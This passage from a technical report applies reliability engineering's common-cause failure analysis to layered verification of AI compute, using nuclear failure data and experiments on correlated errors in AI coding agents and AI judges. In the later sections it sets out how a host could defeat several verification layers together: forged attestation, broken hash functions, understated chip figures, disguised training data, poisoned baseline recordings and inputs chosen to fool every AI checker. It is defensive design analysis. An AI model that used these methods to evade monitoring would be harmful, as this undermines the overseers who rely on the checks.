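Rowlands and El-Shanawany doubt that analysts should try to remove this judgement entirely, because the events are rare and complicated. They suggest using UPM's subfactors to adjust alpha factors calculated from data. Hauge and colleagues do much the same for valves and detectors, starting with a counted value and then applying a checklist.

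### The international nuclear database

*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of reactor records pooled by nine countries, which operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world's total. The records cover groups of similar components that do the same job in one plant. An event counts if it impairs at least two components in a group, and a *complete* event disables the whole group.

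| Equipment | Events | Complete events | Group-years observed | Group-years per complete event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
| Level measurement | 178 | 10 | 11,620 | 1,162 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 25,048 | 1,670 |
| Digital instrumentation and control | 10 | 5 | 59 | 12 |
| All equipment, including other types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,211 |

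On average, a group has one event of any kind in about a hundred years. Digital equipment looks far worse, with ten events in 59 group-years. Half of those events were complete, compared with 8% for the whole database. Ten events in such a short record are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is to be expected if redundant controllers run the same software.

The database also has a category for events that affected different types of component, which contains nine events, none of them complete. They tended to involve electrical power, diesel generators or pipes that connect several systems. Chatri and colleagues consider these events useful for deciding which dependencies to model, but they will need more events to calculate rates.

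Pooling records from different countries is difficult because a minor fault may be reportable in one country and not in another. Becker, Jänkälä and colleagues (2007), in *Dependency Analysis Guidance*, list earlier contributions from Finland, Germany and Sweden. For the drives that move control rods, Sweden had 22 events in nine groups over 21 years, while Germany had one event in 59 groups over seven years. If each country observed all its groups for the whole period, Sweden had one event in about nine group-years and Germany one in 413. Averaging the two would give a rate that fits neither country. Differences in design may explain part of the gap, as may differences in what each country reports or which drives it counts as a group.

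### Causes in the records and points in the checklists

Records can also show whether a checklist gives points for the right defences. Govardhan Rao collected 30 common-cause events from the files of the train manufacturer Alstom and compared their causes with the defences in IEC 61508. The next table adds two types of equipment from the Norwegian study.

| | Design | Operation and maintenance | Environment |
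|---|---|---|---|
| Railway events | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Shutdown valves, Norway | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Pressure transmitters, Norway | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Weight of defences in IEC 61508 | 52% | 20% | 28% |

In all three sets of records, operation and maintenance caused a larger share of events than their weight in IEC 61508. Govardhan Rao calculates that a system with no defences against operational causes can still get a β of 1% for logic and 2% for sensors and actuators. Thirty events from one company are not enough to set new weights, and the boundaries between categories are loose. For example, she counts insufficiently detailed documentation, the most common entry, as an operational cause, though some of those documents may have been written during design.

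The nuclear database supports the same criticism. Chatri and colleagues report that human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects, are the main causes of complete common-cause failures. They also studied 142 events that suggested a poor safety culture, and found that staff actions and inadequate procedures accounted for about 77% of them. A high percentage is unsurprising given how they chose the events. But the same procedure applies to every component in a group, and the same people often carry it out, so one error can affect them all. Chatri and colleagues therefore recommend using different people for tests and maintenance, a defence that both checklists give little weight.

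The Norwegian records also cast doubt on the credit for diagnostic tests. IEC gives this credit only if somebody acts on a detected fault before the second channel fails. Hauge and colleagues found that detected faults often stayed unrepaired for longer than the five days plants typically allowed, sometimes for several weeks. An engineer who claims the credit during design may be relying on repairs the plant will not make in time.

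### Whether analysts agree

A checklist is of little use if two competent people get very different values of β for the same system, and there is little evidence on how often this happens. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how, in the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked ten teams to analyse possible common-cause failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The teams worked on identifying, modelling and quantifying dependent failures, but they did so before UPM and the IEC table existed, so the exercise could not test whether different people give the same answers to either checklist.

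A contractor's report on the exercise, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns that two kinds of error in applying failure data to a system with a different number of redundant components can lead to "extremely pessimistic assessments". Becker and colleagues later compared German, Finnish and Swedish methods on test cases involving diesel generators and pumps, and concluded that the interpretation of the data significantly affected the result. Both exercises concern the analysis of failures, so agreement on checklist scores remains poorly documented.

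Several teams could close this gap with little effort by independently scoring the same design documents, without waiting for a failure. A verifier could do this with a checklist for AI verification layers before anyone installs the layers. Wide disagreement would show that β depended on who filled in the form, though agreement would not prove the scores right.

### Records and layers that nobody has deployed

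The Norwegian values are most relevant to pairs of similar instruments. Two power meters of the same model in one data centre resemble two process transmitters, so 15% is a more defensible first guess for their accidental failures than any value in the IEC table. For two unlike layers, such as network taps and a whistleblower programme, the closest records are the nine nuclear events that affected more than one type of component, and even those involved machines connected by cables and pipes.

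A verification regime would take too long to collect enough failure records of its own. If 20 sites each had one group of layers, and the layers failed as often as reactor equipment, there would be one event of any kind every five years and one complete event every 60 years. Hauge and colleagues consider even a working oil installation too small to confirm the β that its designers assumed. If the assumed β were 10% and the installation then had no common-cause failures for ten years, they would lower β somewhat, but not to zero.

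Most of the Norwegian failures are known only because plants test their equipment on a schedule, typically once a year. A valve that fails to close during a test enters the records even if no accident ever required it to close. Testing a verifier in the same way would require staged violations.

The records are more useful as a source of checklist questions. In the largest level transmitter event, nine transmitters gave wrong readings because the designers had chosen a measuring principle that did not suit the vessels, so better maintenance would not have helped. Two verification layers could have the same problem if both look for unusual power use and the host can run a forbidden workload at normal power. A checklist for such layers should therefore include a question about whether each layer can detect the violation route when it works as designed.

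## Experiments: how often separately built checkers fail together

Both checklists give credit for building channels separately. IEC 61508 gives 2 of its 100 points for logic for using different designers, and UPM counts diversity within one of its eight subfactors. Software and AI systems would analyse much of the evidence in a verification regime, and researchers have measured how much developing such systems separately helps.

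### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority's answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version.

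Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255.

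Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, which suggests that the students' inexperience raised the number of failures. Inexperience alone would not explain why the failures coincided.

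### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they work alone. They asked the students which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, and the answers were "surprisingly similar".

Eckhardt and Lee had developed a theory of this effect, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that write and check software. Let a(x) be the probability that one checker fails on input x, and b(x) the probability that the other does. Even if the checkers are independent on each particular input,

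P(both fail) = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E is the average over all inputs. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose two checkers each fail on 5% of easy inputs and 55% of hard ones, and one input in ten is hard. Each fails on 10% of inputs overall, so multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 1%. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%. Applying the shared-part formulas to these rates would give β = 0.27, although the checkers have no part in common.

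Littlewood and Miller pointed out that the covariance can also be negative. If one checker fails on 5% of half the inputs and 15% of the rest, and the other has these rates reversed, they fail together on only 0.75%, less than the 1% expected under independence. To achieve this, designers need methods that are prone to fail on different inputs. Hiring a second team to use the same method is unlikely to be enough.

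### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 AI models with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

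The ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, five joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but there were 419.

Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

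The 21 programs with at least one failure form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 65% of pairs written by the same agent system and 55% of pairs written by different ones, so using a different system helped only a little.

Redundancy still had some value. Ron and colleagues tested every group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting eliminated the bad program's isolated errors but could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

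A single specification might be unusually prone to shared mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. They measured the improvement from three-program voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Voting achieved 27% of the expected improvement when all three programs came from one model and 44% when they came from at least two. The best pair of models reached 59%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution had almost no effect.

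They also read through about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying mistake. Two checkers can therefore share a fault even when their test results differ.

Checkers' failures were more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allows. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because the score rises with the number of tests and there were about twice as many tests of extreme inputs. But any real increase would matter for verification, because a host can choose the cases that checkers are more likely to get wrong.

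### Two agents with one model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, varied how much two AI agents had in common. The agents carried out retail and financial tasks, and an agent failed if it broke a firm rule, such as a refund policy or a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the agents, so there was no AI judge to add errors. The first agent always ran the same Mistral model, while the second ran one of three models. Each pairing completed 6,000 missions.

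The shared-part formulas can turn these results into a β. Both agents succeed only if no shared cause is at work and neither fails for its own reasons, so

1 − γ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / P(neither fails)

where γ is the probability of a shared cause, and p₁ and p₂ are the agents' failure rates. With the same model in both agents, γ = 0.3624. Dividing by the better agent's failure rate of 0.3715 gives β = 0.98. The average of the two failure rates would give 0.95.

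| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | β for the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.98 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.96 |
| Another vendor's model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.89 |

A second agent with the same model succeeded on only 8% of the missions that the first one failed, so it was almost useless as a check. With another vendor's model, this rose to 13%. All three values of β are far above 0.30, the maximum that UPM can give.

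In the main experiment, the first agent passed its work to the second, so some joint failures may be errors the second agent inherited. Because this weakens the experiment as a test of redundancy, Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the agents could not see each other's work. When at least one of two same-model agents failed, both failed in about 84% of cases, compared with 90% in the main experiment, so inherited errors can't explain most of the dependence.

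Using a different model significantly reduced the association in all three arrangements. Choosing one from another vendor rather than the same vendor made no consistent further difference. This is weak evidence against vendor diversity, because Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one replacement from the same vendor and one from another, and the replacements also differed in ability. Still, Ghanem gives a reason to expect a limited benefit, which is that models from different vendors usually have different training procedures but may have learned from much of the same public data.

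### Nine judges and about two votes

A larger panel offers more chances for someone to disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

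n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

If ρ stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, hardly more than the 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families. Telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

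Some items were ambiguous, so a judge's "error" could be a reasonable minority opinion. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

### From two votes to β = 0.46

This panel is the source of the β of 0.46 that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for AI reviewers from different vendors. Setting n_eff to 2 and n to 9 gives ρ = 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the probability that both miss is

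p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.0100 + 0.0394 = 0.049

The probability that neither reviewer misses is then 0.849. The formula used for the paired agents gives γ = 1 − 0.9² / 0.849 = 0.046, so β = 0.046 / 0.10 = 0.46. The assumed 10% miss rate makes little difference, since β would be 0.49 with Kohli's average error rate of 32% and measured correlation of 0.391.

The value 0.46, like any β calculated from pairs, is only an upper bound on the dependence that the shared parts cause, because some of the correlation may come from faults that are hard for every reviewer.

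Kohli's results for the whole panel suggest that the bound is much too high. The table compares these results with three models, each given the panel's average error rate. The shared-part and difficulty models are also given the panel's average correlation, but the judges in the difficulty model share no parts.

| Items out of 1,000 | Observed | Independent judges | Shared-part model | Difficulty model |
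|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 290 | 29 | 116 | 288 |
| All nine wrong | 51 | 0 | 158 | 47 |

The difficulty model fits almost exactly, while the shared-part model predicts three times too many items on which every judge is wrong. A floor of β = 0.46 is therefore probably too pessimistic for a large group of AI reviewers.

The models mostly shared difficulties that did not show up in people's disagreements about the items. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed by similar amounts. The correlation between judges' errors would have survived the shuffle if human disagreement explained it, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. A human reviewer might therefore catch some of the errors that a tenth model would repeat.

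### What carries over to verification layers

The results are most relevant where two programs or AI systems analyse the same evidence, for example if the verifier and a third country each use an AI model to classify the same network traffic. The IEC table's β of 1% to 10% could not be justified for such a pair. A more reasonable starting assumption is 40% to 90% when the models differ and nearly 100% when they are the same. The range for different models is a judgement based on two studies of other tasks, so the verifier would need to test the actual pair.

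Dependence may be lower when layers use different evidence. Every judge in Kohli's panel read the same sentences, and every program in the 1986 experiment received the same radar data. If instead one AI system analysed power readings and another analysed network traffic, a workload that is hard to recognise in one data source might be obvious in the other. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows a negative covariance for this kind of diversity. But a host could disguise the workload in both sources.

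The experiments used random inputs or standard collections of problems, with no opponent choosing inputs to fool the checkers. A host could test its own copies of the verifier's models until it found a violation that fooled them all. The experiments also counted both false alarms and misses as failures, so the resulting correlations may be wrong for misses alone.

Most of the AI models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models should fail less often, but it is unclear whether their remaining failures will coincide less. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues in which errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

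The studies cover mistakes in solving problems, so they cannot provide a β for a power meter that drifts or an employee who is afraid to report a violation. The geometrical errors that programmers shared in the 1986 software experiment are no guide to whether two employees would both keep silent.

A successful test also could not establish the very low joint miss probabilities that independent layers would have. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. A verifier would have to stage millions of violations to check whether six layers together miss only one in a million.

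## Design documents: what compute verification layers share

Because there are no joint misses to count, the main evidence of dependence between the six verification layers is in the proposals themselves. A reader can look for a key, a firm or a document that two layers both need, just as an engineer can see from a wiring plan that two channels run through one cable tray.

Baker and colleagues sorted their more promising methods into layers with distinct assumptions and as little overlap as possible, but some overlap remained. They describe only one off-chip way to test whether declared models have the required properties, which is to run evaluations on separate, secured chips, so the network taps and the analog sensors would both depend on it. In the chip-based layer, chips that block forbidden work protect against hidden data centres only after someone has found the chip factories and perhaps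 the older clusters, probably through staff, spies or satellite images. Baker and colleagues accept that this makes the layer only partly redundant for that task.

The design documents do not list the shared parts of each layer, so the table below compiles them from the documents' text and later proposals. "Heavily" means that the layer cannot work without the part. "Partly" means that only some versions of the layer need the part, or that the layer also gets information from elsewhere.

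| Layer | Keys and algorithms | Chip vendor | Equipment at the host's site | Declaration | Analysis cluster | Candour of the host's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily | Partly | No |
| Network taps | Partly | Partly | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily | No |
| Analog sensors | Partly | Partly | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Heavily |
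| Interviews | No | No | No | Partly | No | Heavily |
| National intelligence | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

The taps and the analog sensors have the same entries in every column, so they are much less independent than their different physics suggests. The table shows only which causes could reach a layer. The proposals contain no data on how often those causes would make the layer miss a violation.

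### Signing keys and algorithms

The chip-based layer relies on *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. The chip also signs records of its work with a stored private key, which the host must not be able to read or overwrite. The verifier checks each signature with the matching public key. It also needs a certificate from someone who vouches that this key belongs to a genuine chip. That certificate usually depends on another, and the chain ends at a *root certificate*, which the verifier has to trust without further proof. For commercial chips, the vendor normally controls the root.

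*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, secure boot accepts only signed firmware, and a protected area of the server's central processor checks the chip's attestation reports. The central processor often comes from a different company, but an attacker who defeats either processor may be able to falsify the result, so the second company does not add redundancy.

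The damage from a stolen key depends on the key. A host with one chip's key could forge that chip's records. A host with the key that approves firmware could make every chip of that type run software that reports falsely, and one with the root key could vouch for chips that do not exist. Researchers have more than once recovered attestation keys from commercial processors. Baker and colleagues point out that revoking a key stops its theft from causing permanent harm, but somebody has to discover the theft first, and the forged records look genuine until then.

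Other layers depend on cryptography in less obvious ways. A tap is useless if the chips encrypt their traffic and the host keeps the key, so Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the key only to chips that the host can supervise. A later design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), places a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway records a *hash* of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that should be practically impossible to reproduce with different data. The verifier can later demand that selected traffic be sent to a separate facility for checking. If somebody broke the hash function, a host could hand over innocent data with the right fingerprint.

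The whistleblower programme might also use a hash. In one version, employees look at the host's claims on a supervised computer, and the verifier takes a hash of them to confirm that the host made the same claims elsewhere. A host that could defeat the hash function could show its employees a true account and the verifier a false one. The taps and the seemingly unrelated whistleblower programme would then share a weakness. Analog sensors need the least cryptography, because inspectors can read the logs on site.

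Separate keys do not protect against a weakness in the algorithm that uses them. In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

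The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, "have always existed". Such a flaw affects every key used with the algorithm, regardless of who made the chip or how well the verifier guards the building. If two layers have different vendors and keys but sign their records with the same algorithm, one discovery could let a host forge both sets of records. The host might also be able to backdate forged records, unless the verifier had already stored its own copies.

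Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. A verifier should do the same, but the coupling remains if every layer moves to the same new algorithm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The attack affects no production system, but it shows that new schemes can fail too. It is safer to give the layers signature algorithms based on different mathematics. NIST has standardised one post-quantum signature scheme based on lattices and another based on hash functions, so two layers could use one each.

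Chips are the hardest part to change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, for the claim that an algorithm built into hardware cannot be updated, so dropping it means replacing the hardware. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100 chips at $120 billion. A verifier who discovers after the chips are in place that they share an algorithm with the taps may have to change the taps instead.

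### One vendor in several roles

A single firm may design the chip, approve its firmware and supply the service that checks its attestation reports. Ordinary customers accept this because the vendor has little reason to deceive them. But a verifier has to consider that the vendor may cooperate with the host, perhaps because both are in the same country and their government requires it. If so, attestation gives the verifier only the vendor's own claims about its product.

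Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer authority over firmware from the vendor to the verifier. This would remove one of the vendor's roles, but the vendor would still have designed the circuits. To find a hidden circuit, the verifier would have to take sample chips apart, scan them layer by layer and compare the scans with a design the vendor had disclosed. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among unsolved research problems.

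The vendor can also affect the other technical layers. The most informative taps would read the traffic between individual AI chips, but the connections are proprietary and the memory is in the same package as the chip, so the vendor would probably have to help redesign the hardware. Taps between servers need less vendor help but capture less of the traffic.

Analog sensors depend on the vendor's performance figures. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier counts the hours the chips were active and checks whether the declared work would have filled them. Suppose a chip can do 100 units of work per hour, but the vendor states 80. A host that declares 80 units per hour appears to have used the chip fully, while a fifth of its capacity is free for undeclared work. If the same vendor also controls attestation, one dishonest firm could defeat both layers. The verifier can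 test for understated figures by comparing new chips with known ones.

Re-running the host's work has a similar problem, because the easiest way to reproduce a calculation is on the same model of chip, which may contain the same hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest having the host convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware. They also consider simulating the chip in software, but an expert they interviewed warned that this is about 10,000 times as expensive and practical only on a very small scale.

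*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares *trusted execution environments*, the protected areas of a processor on which attestation depends, with ways to check a calculation without trusting the hardware vendor. Trusted execution environments are fast but require that trust. Having several providers run the same calculation requires only one of them to be honest. Replaying a sample of training takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware but require a lot of computation, and a verifier who replaced attestation with them would depend more on cryptographic algorithms.

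Buying from several vendors reduces the risk from one dishonest firm but protects less against honest mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. Both companies were solving similar problems under similar commercial pressure, because customers pay for speed, and security features can slow a chip down.

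Baker and colleagues' best argument for treating taps and sensors as independent of the chips is that the makers of these devices do not face this pressure. An external device can have a simple, open design, and the verifier can buy it from a trusted supplier. If the verifier does this and tests the chip vendor's performance figures before accepting them, the vendor creates fairly little dependence between the chips and the external devices.

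### Instruments on the host's premises

The taps, power meters and cameras would be in the host's building and probably run on its electricity. The same people or equipment may install, power, calibrate and repair the instruments for two layers.

If the host's electricians fit both the taps and the meters, they can make the same error in both, or follow the same instruction to install them wrongly. If both run on one circuit, a power cut disables them together, possibly when the host chooses. Calibration could cause the same problem as in the level transmitter case. A meter that reads 5% low could hide a corresponding amount of computation, and a reference instrument that is 5% wrong could introduce the same error into every meter in the building. A repair may require a technician to open a sealed case, after which the old seal can't show whether anyone else has opened it.

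Baker and colleagues explain how the two sides could come to trust such devices. The sides would agree on a simple design, perhaps develop it together, and let the host oversee manufacturing and check that the devices contain nothing for spying or sabotage. The verifier would rely on trusted suppliers, cases that reveal tampering, and inspections of a random sample. Baker and colleagues do not say which organisations would do the work, so it is still unclear who would calibrate and repair the devices. This matters because precise accounting might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One per server rack would be easier to maintain but less precise.

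These defences can themselves become shared parts. If the taps and meters have the same type of case, a host that learns to open one without leaving a trace can probably open the other. If one set of cameras watches both, a host that learns to evade the cameras can probably tamper with both.

Recent experiments on power measurement mostly assume that nobody tampers with the meter. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current to a single AI chip for 23.4 hours and assumed that the verifier owns the probe and the operator cannot touch it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings. Both assumptions are reasonable for testing whether the measurement contains useful information, but they exclude the tampering that would make a meter and a tap fail together.

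A meter further from the chips could be easier to protect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training in a whole data centre's simulated power supply. With two meter readings per second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight hiding strategies escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. A verifier could place such a meter where the supply enters the site, well away from the taps and the host's technicians. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

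A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine measurements of power, heat and network traffic in continuous on-site checks of chip use. A technical body created by the treaty would lead the work of developing the methods. This would keep the host from choosing them, but a mistake in the body's procedures could affect every instrument at every site.

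The draft has a good provision for instruments that stop working. If the technical body decides that its methods no longer give enough assurance, the host must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. IEC 61508 gives credit for diagnostic tests only when a detected fault leads to a comparable action before the second channel fails.

### How nuclear inspectors handle shared and paired devices

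For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected facilities owned by others to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the agency collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Baker and colleagues borrow several of its practices. Inspectors read the instruments' logs on site under the facility owner's supervision, and the owner may examine a random sample of the instruments for unauthorised functions.

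Sometimes the plant's operator and the inspectors need the same measurement and share an instrument. The IAEA must still be able to reach its own conclusion, so it *authenticates* the equipment by establishing that the data come from the right sensor and that nobody has altered or replaced them. Inspectors can seal the sensor and its cable in enclosures that show tampering, and the equipment can sign the data before the signal reaches the operator's branch. Inspectors can also test the instrument with their own reference source or compare its readings with a separate measurement.

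The host and the verifier could share a data centre's power meters in the same way, since the host needs them for cooling and billing. The verifier would have to take its copy of the signal from the meter before the host's software could change it, have its own reference instrument for calibration, and authenticate the meter again after a repair.

Where nuclear material is difficult to remeasure, the IAEA may use *dual containment and surveillance*, in which two devices cover each plausible diversion path (the nuclear counterpart of a violation route). The devices must work independently and must not share a failure mode or a tampering method. A seal and a camera can qualify, as can two different types of seal, but two copies of the same seal cannot.

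This rule is stricter than either beta-factor checklist, because a shared weakness rules out the pair instead of taking a few points off its score. The rule also applies to each diversion path separately, so a pair that is independent on one path may be unacceptable on another. A tap and a power meter in identical cases would fail on any path that involved opening the cases. With different cases, power supplies and recorders, they might pass.

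But even a pair that passed would be less secure than the nuclear comparison suggests. Seals and cameras preserve knowledge inspectors already have. If inspectors measured a container's contents before sealing it, an intact seal is evidence that the same material is still inside. Taps and power meters usually have no such measured baseline, because the verifier compares their readings with the host's declarations.

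### The host's declaration

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the declaration contains model weights, training and usage data, code and intermediate results. Confidentiality-preserving technology would let the verifier test this material without seeing most of it. All three technical layers use the declaration. Software on the chips checks that the declared weights and data are the ones in use, and the verifier compares the readings from the taps and sensors with the declared work.

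These tests would probably catch simple lies. If the host reports only half its work, the chips draw more power than the reported work would need, and if it invents a result, the trusted computers cannot reproduce it. Sharing a declaration does no harm in these cases, because each layer compares it with a different physical fact.

The declaration is more dangerous when it correctly describes what the chips did but hides what the work was for. Baker and colleagues give the example of disguised biological data. If the host declares the disguised data and trains on them, the traffic and power match the declaration, and a re-run produces the same model. Every layer correctly confirms that the declared work took place, and only a test of what the data mean could reveal the violation.

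They also warn that a host could design code or data to defeat verification. This could undermine the re-runs, the chips' signed records, the accounting of computing power and the safety evaluations, which come from all three technical layers. Their main defence is to examine the code and data for suspicious features. This examination can strengthen the other methods but cannot complete any of the verifier's tasks alone. If all three layers use the same examination, they also share its blind spots.

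Power measurements depend on the declaration more than one might expect. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

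With further restrictions on the host, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. The calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, which a meter "cannot by itself confirm". The sensor layer therefore becomes much more precise when other checks support it, but also more dependent on those checks. If the same re-runs also support the tap layer, successfully deceiving the verifier during the re-runs would weaken both layers.

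Recording permitted work on the host's own chips avoids some of these problems. Kimpson trained a detector only on such recordings and had it flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The recordings then become the weak point. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, constant alarms make the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work.

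Kimpson suggests running a workload that the verifier knows is training, to see whether the detector reacts. This test reveals some corrupted recordings but not all. If the verifier also used recordings from the same session to interpret the taps, both layers would rely on the same corrupted reference whenever the test missed the corruption.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, offer a way to count such dependencies in groups of AI reviewers that vote on whether to approve an action. They look for the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to cause a wrong approval. If approval takes three of five votes and three of the five reviewers read the same outdated data, that number is one. They prove that it can still be one in an arbitrarily large group.

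The same count can be applied to verification layers. Suppose the verifier clears the host only when no layer raises an alarm. One misleading declaration reaches the chips, the taps and the sensors, so the count for these three layers is one. Adding a fourth technical layer that used the same declaration would not change the count. He and Yu stress that a fault that reaches a reviewer does not always mislead it, so a count of one is a warning but does not give a value for β.

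Their proofs also show that discovering another shared source can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. An incomplete list of shared parts can therefore make the layers look more independent than they are, so the verifier has good reason to trace each declaration back to the systems and people that produced it. Two declarations may come from one database.

### Clusters that analyse several layers' data

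The readings from taps and sensors are useless until somebody analyses them. Baker and colleagues propose *trusted clusters*, groups of computers that the verifier supplies and operates while the host controls what information leaves. The tap and sensor layers would need such a cluster, and the chip-based layer might use it to test its signed records. Evaluations of declared models could run there too.

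If one cluster serves all these purposes, a fault in its operating system or in the verifier's software could affect every result. The rules that protect the host's secrets make such a fault harder to notice, because the cluster might report only whether the host passed. A verifier who receives three passes cannot tell whether three analyses worked or one fault produced all three passes.

Baker and colleagues suggest running calculations on devices from different suppliers, which would expose a hidden flaw in one supplier's hardware. It would not catch a mistake in the analysis program if every device runs the same program. They also consider AI agents that design new tests as they go and whose memory the operators can wipe afterwards. In the experiments with paired AI agents, agents with the same model nearly always failed together, which is a strong reason to avoid using the same model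 for both layers.

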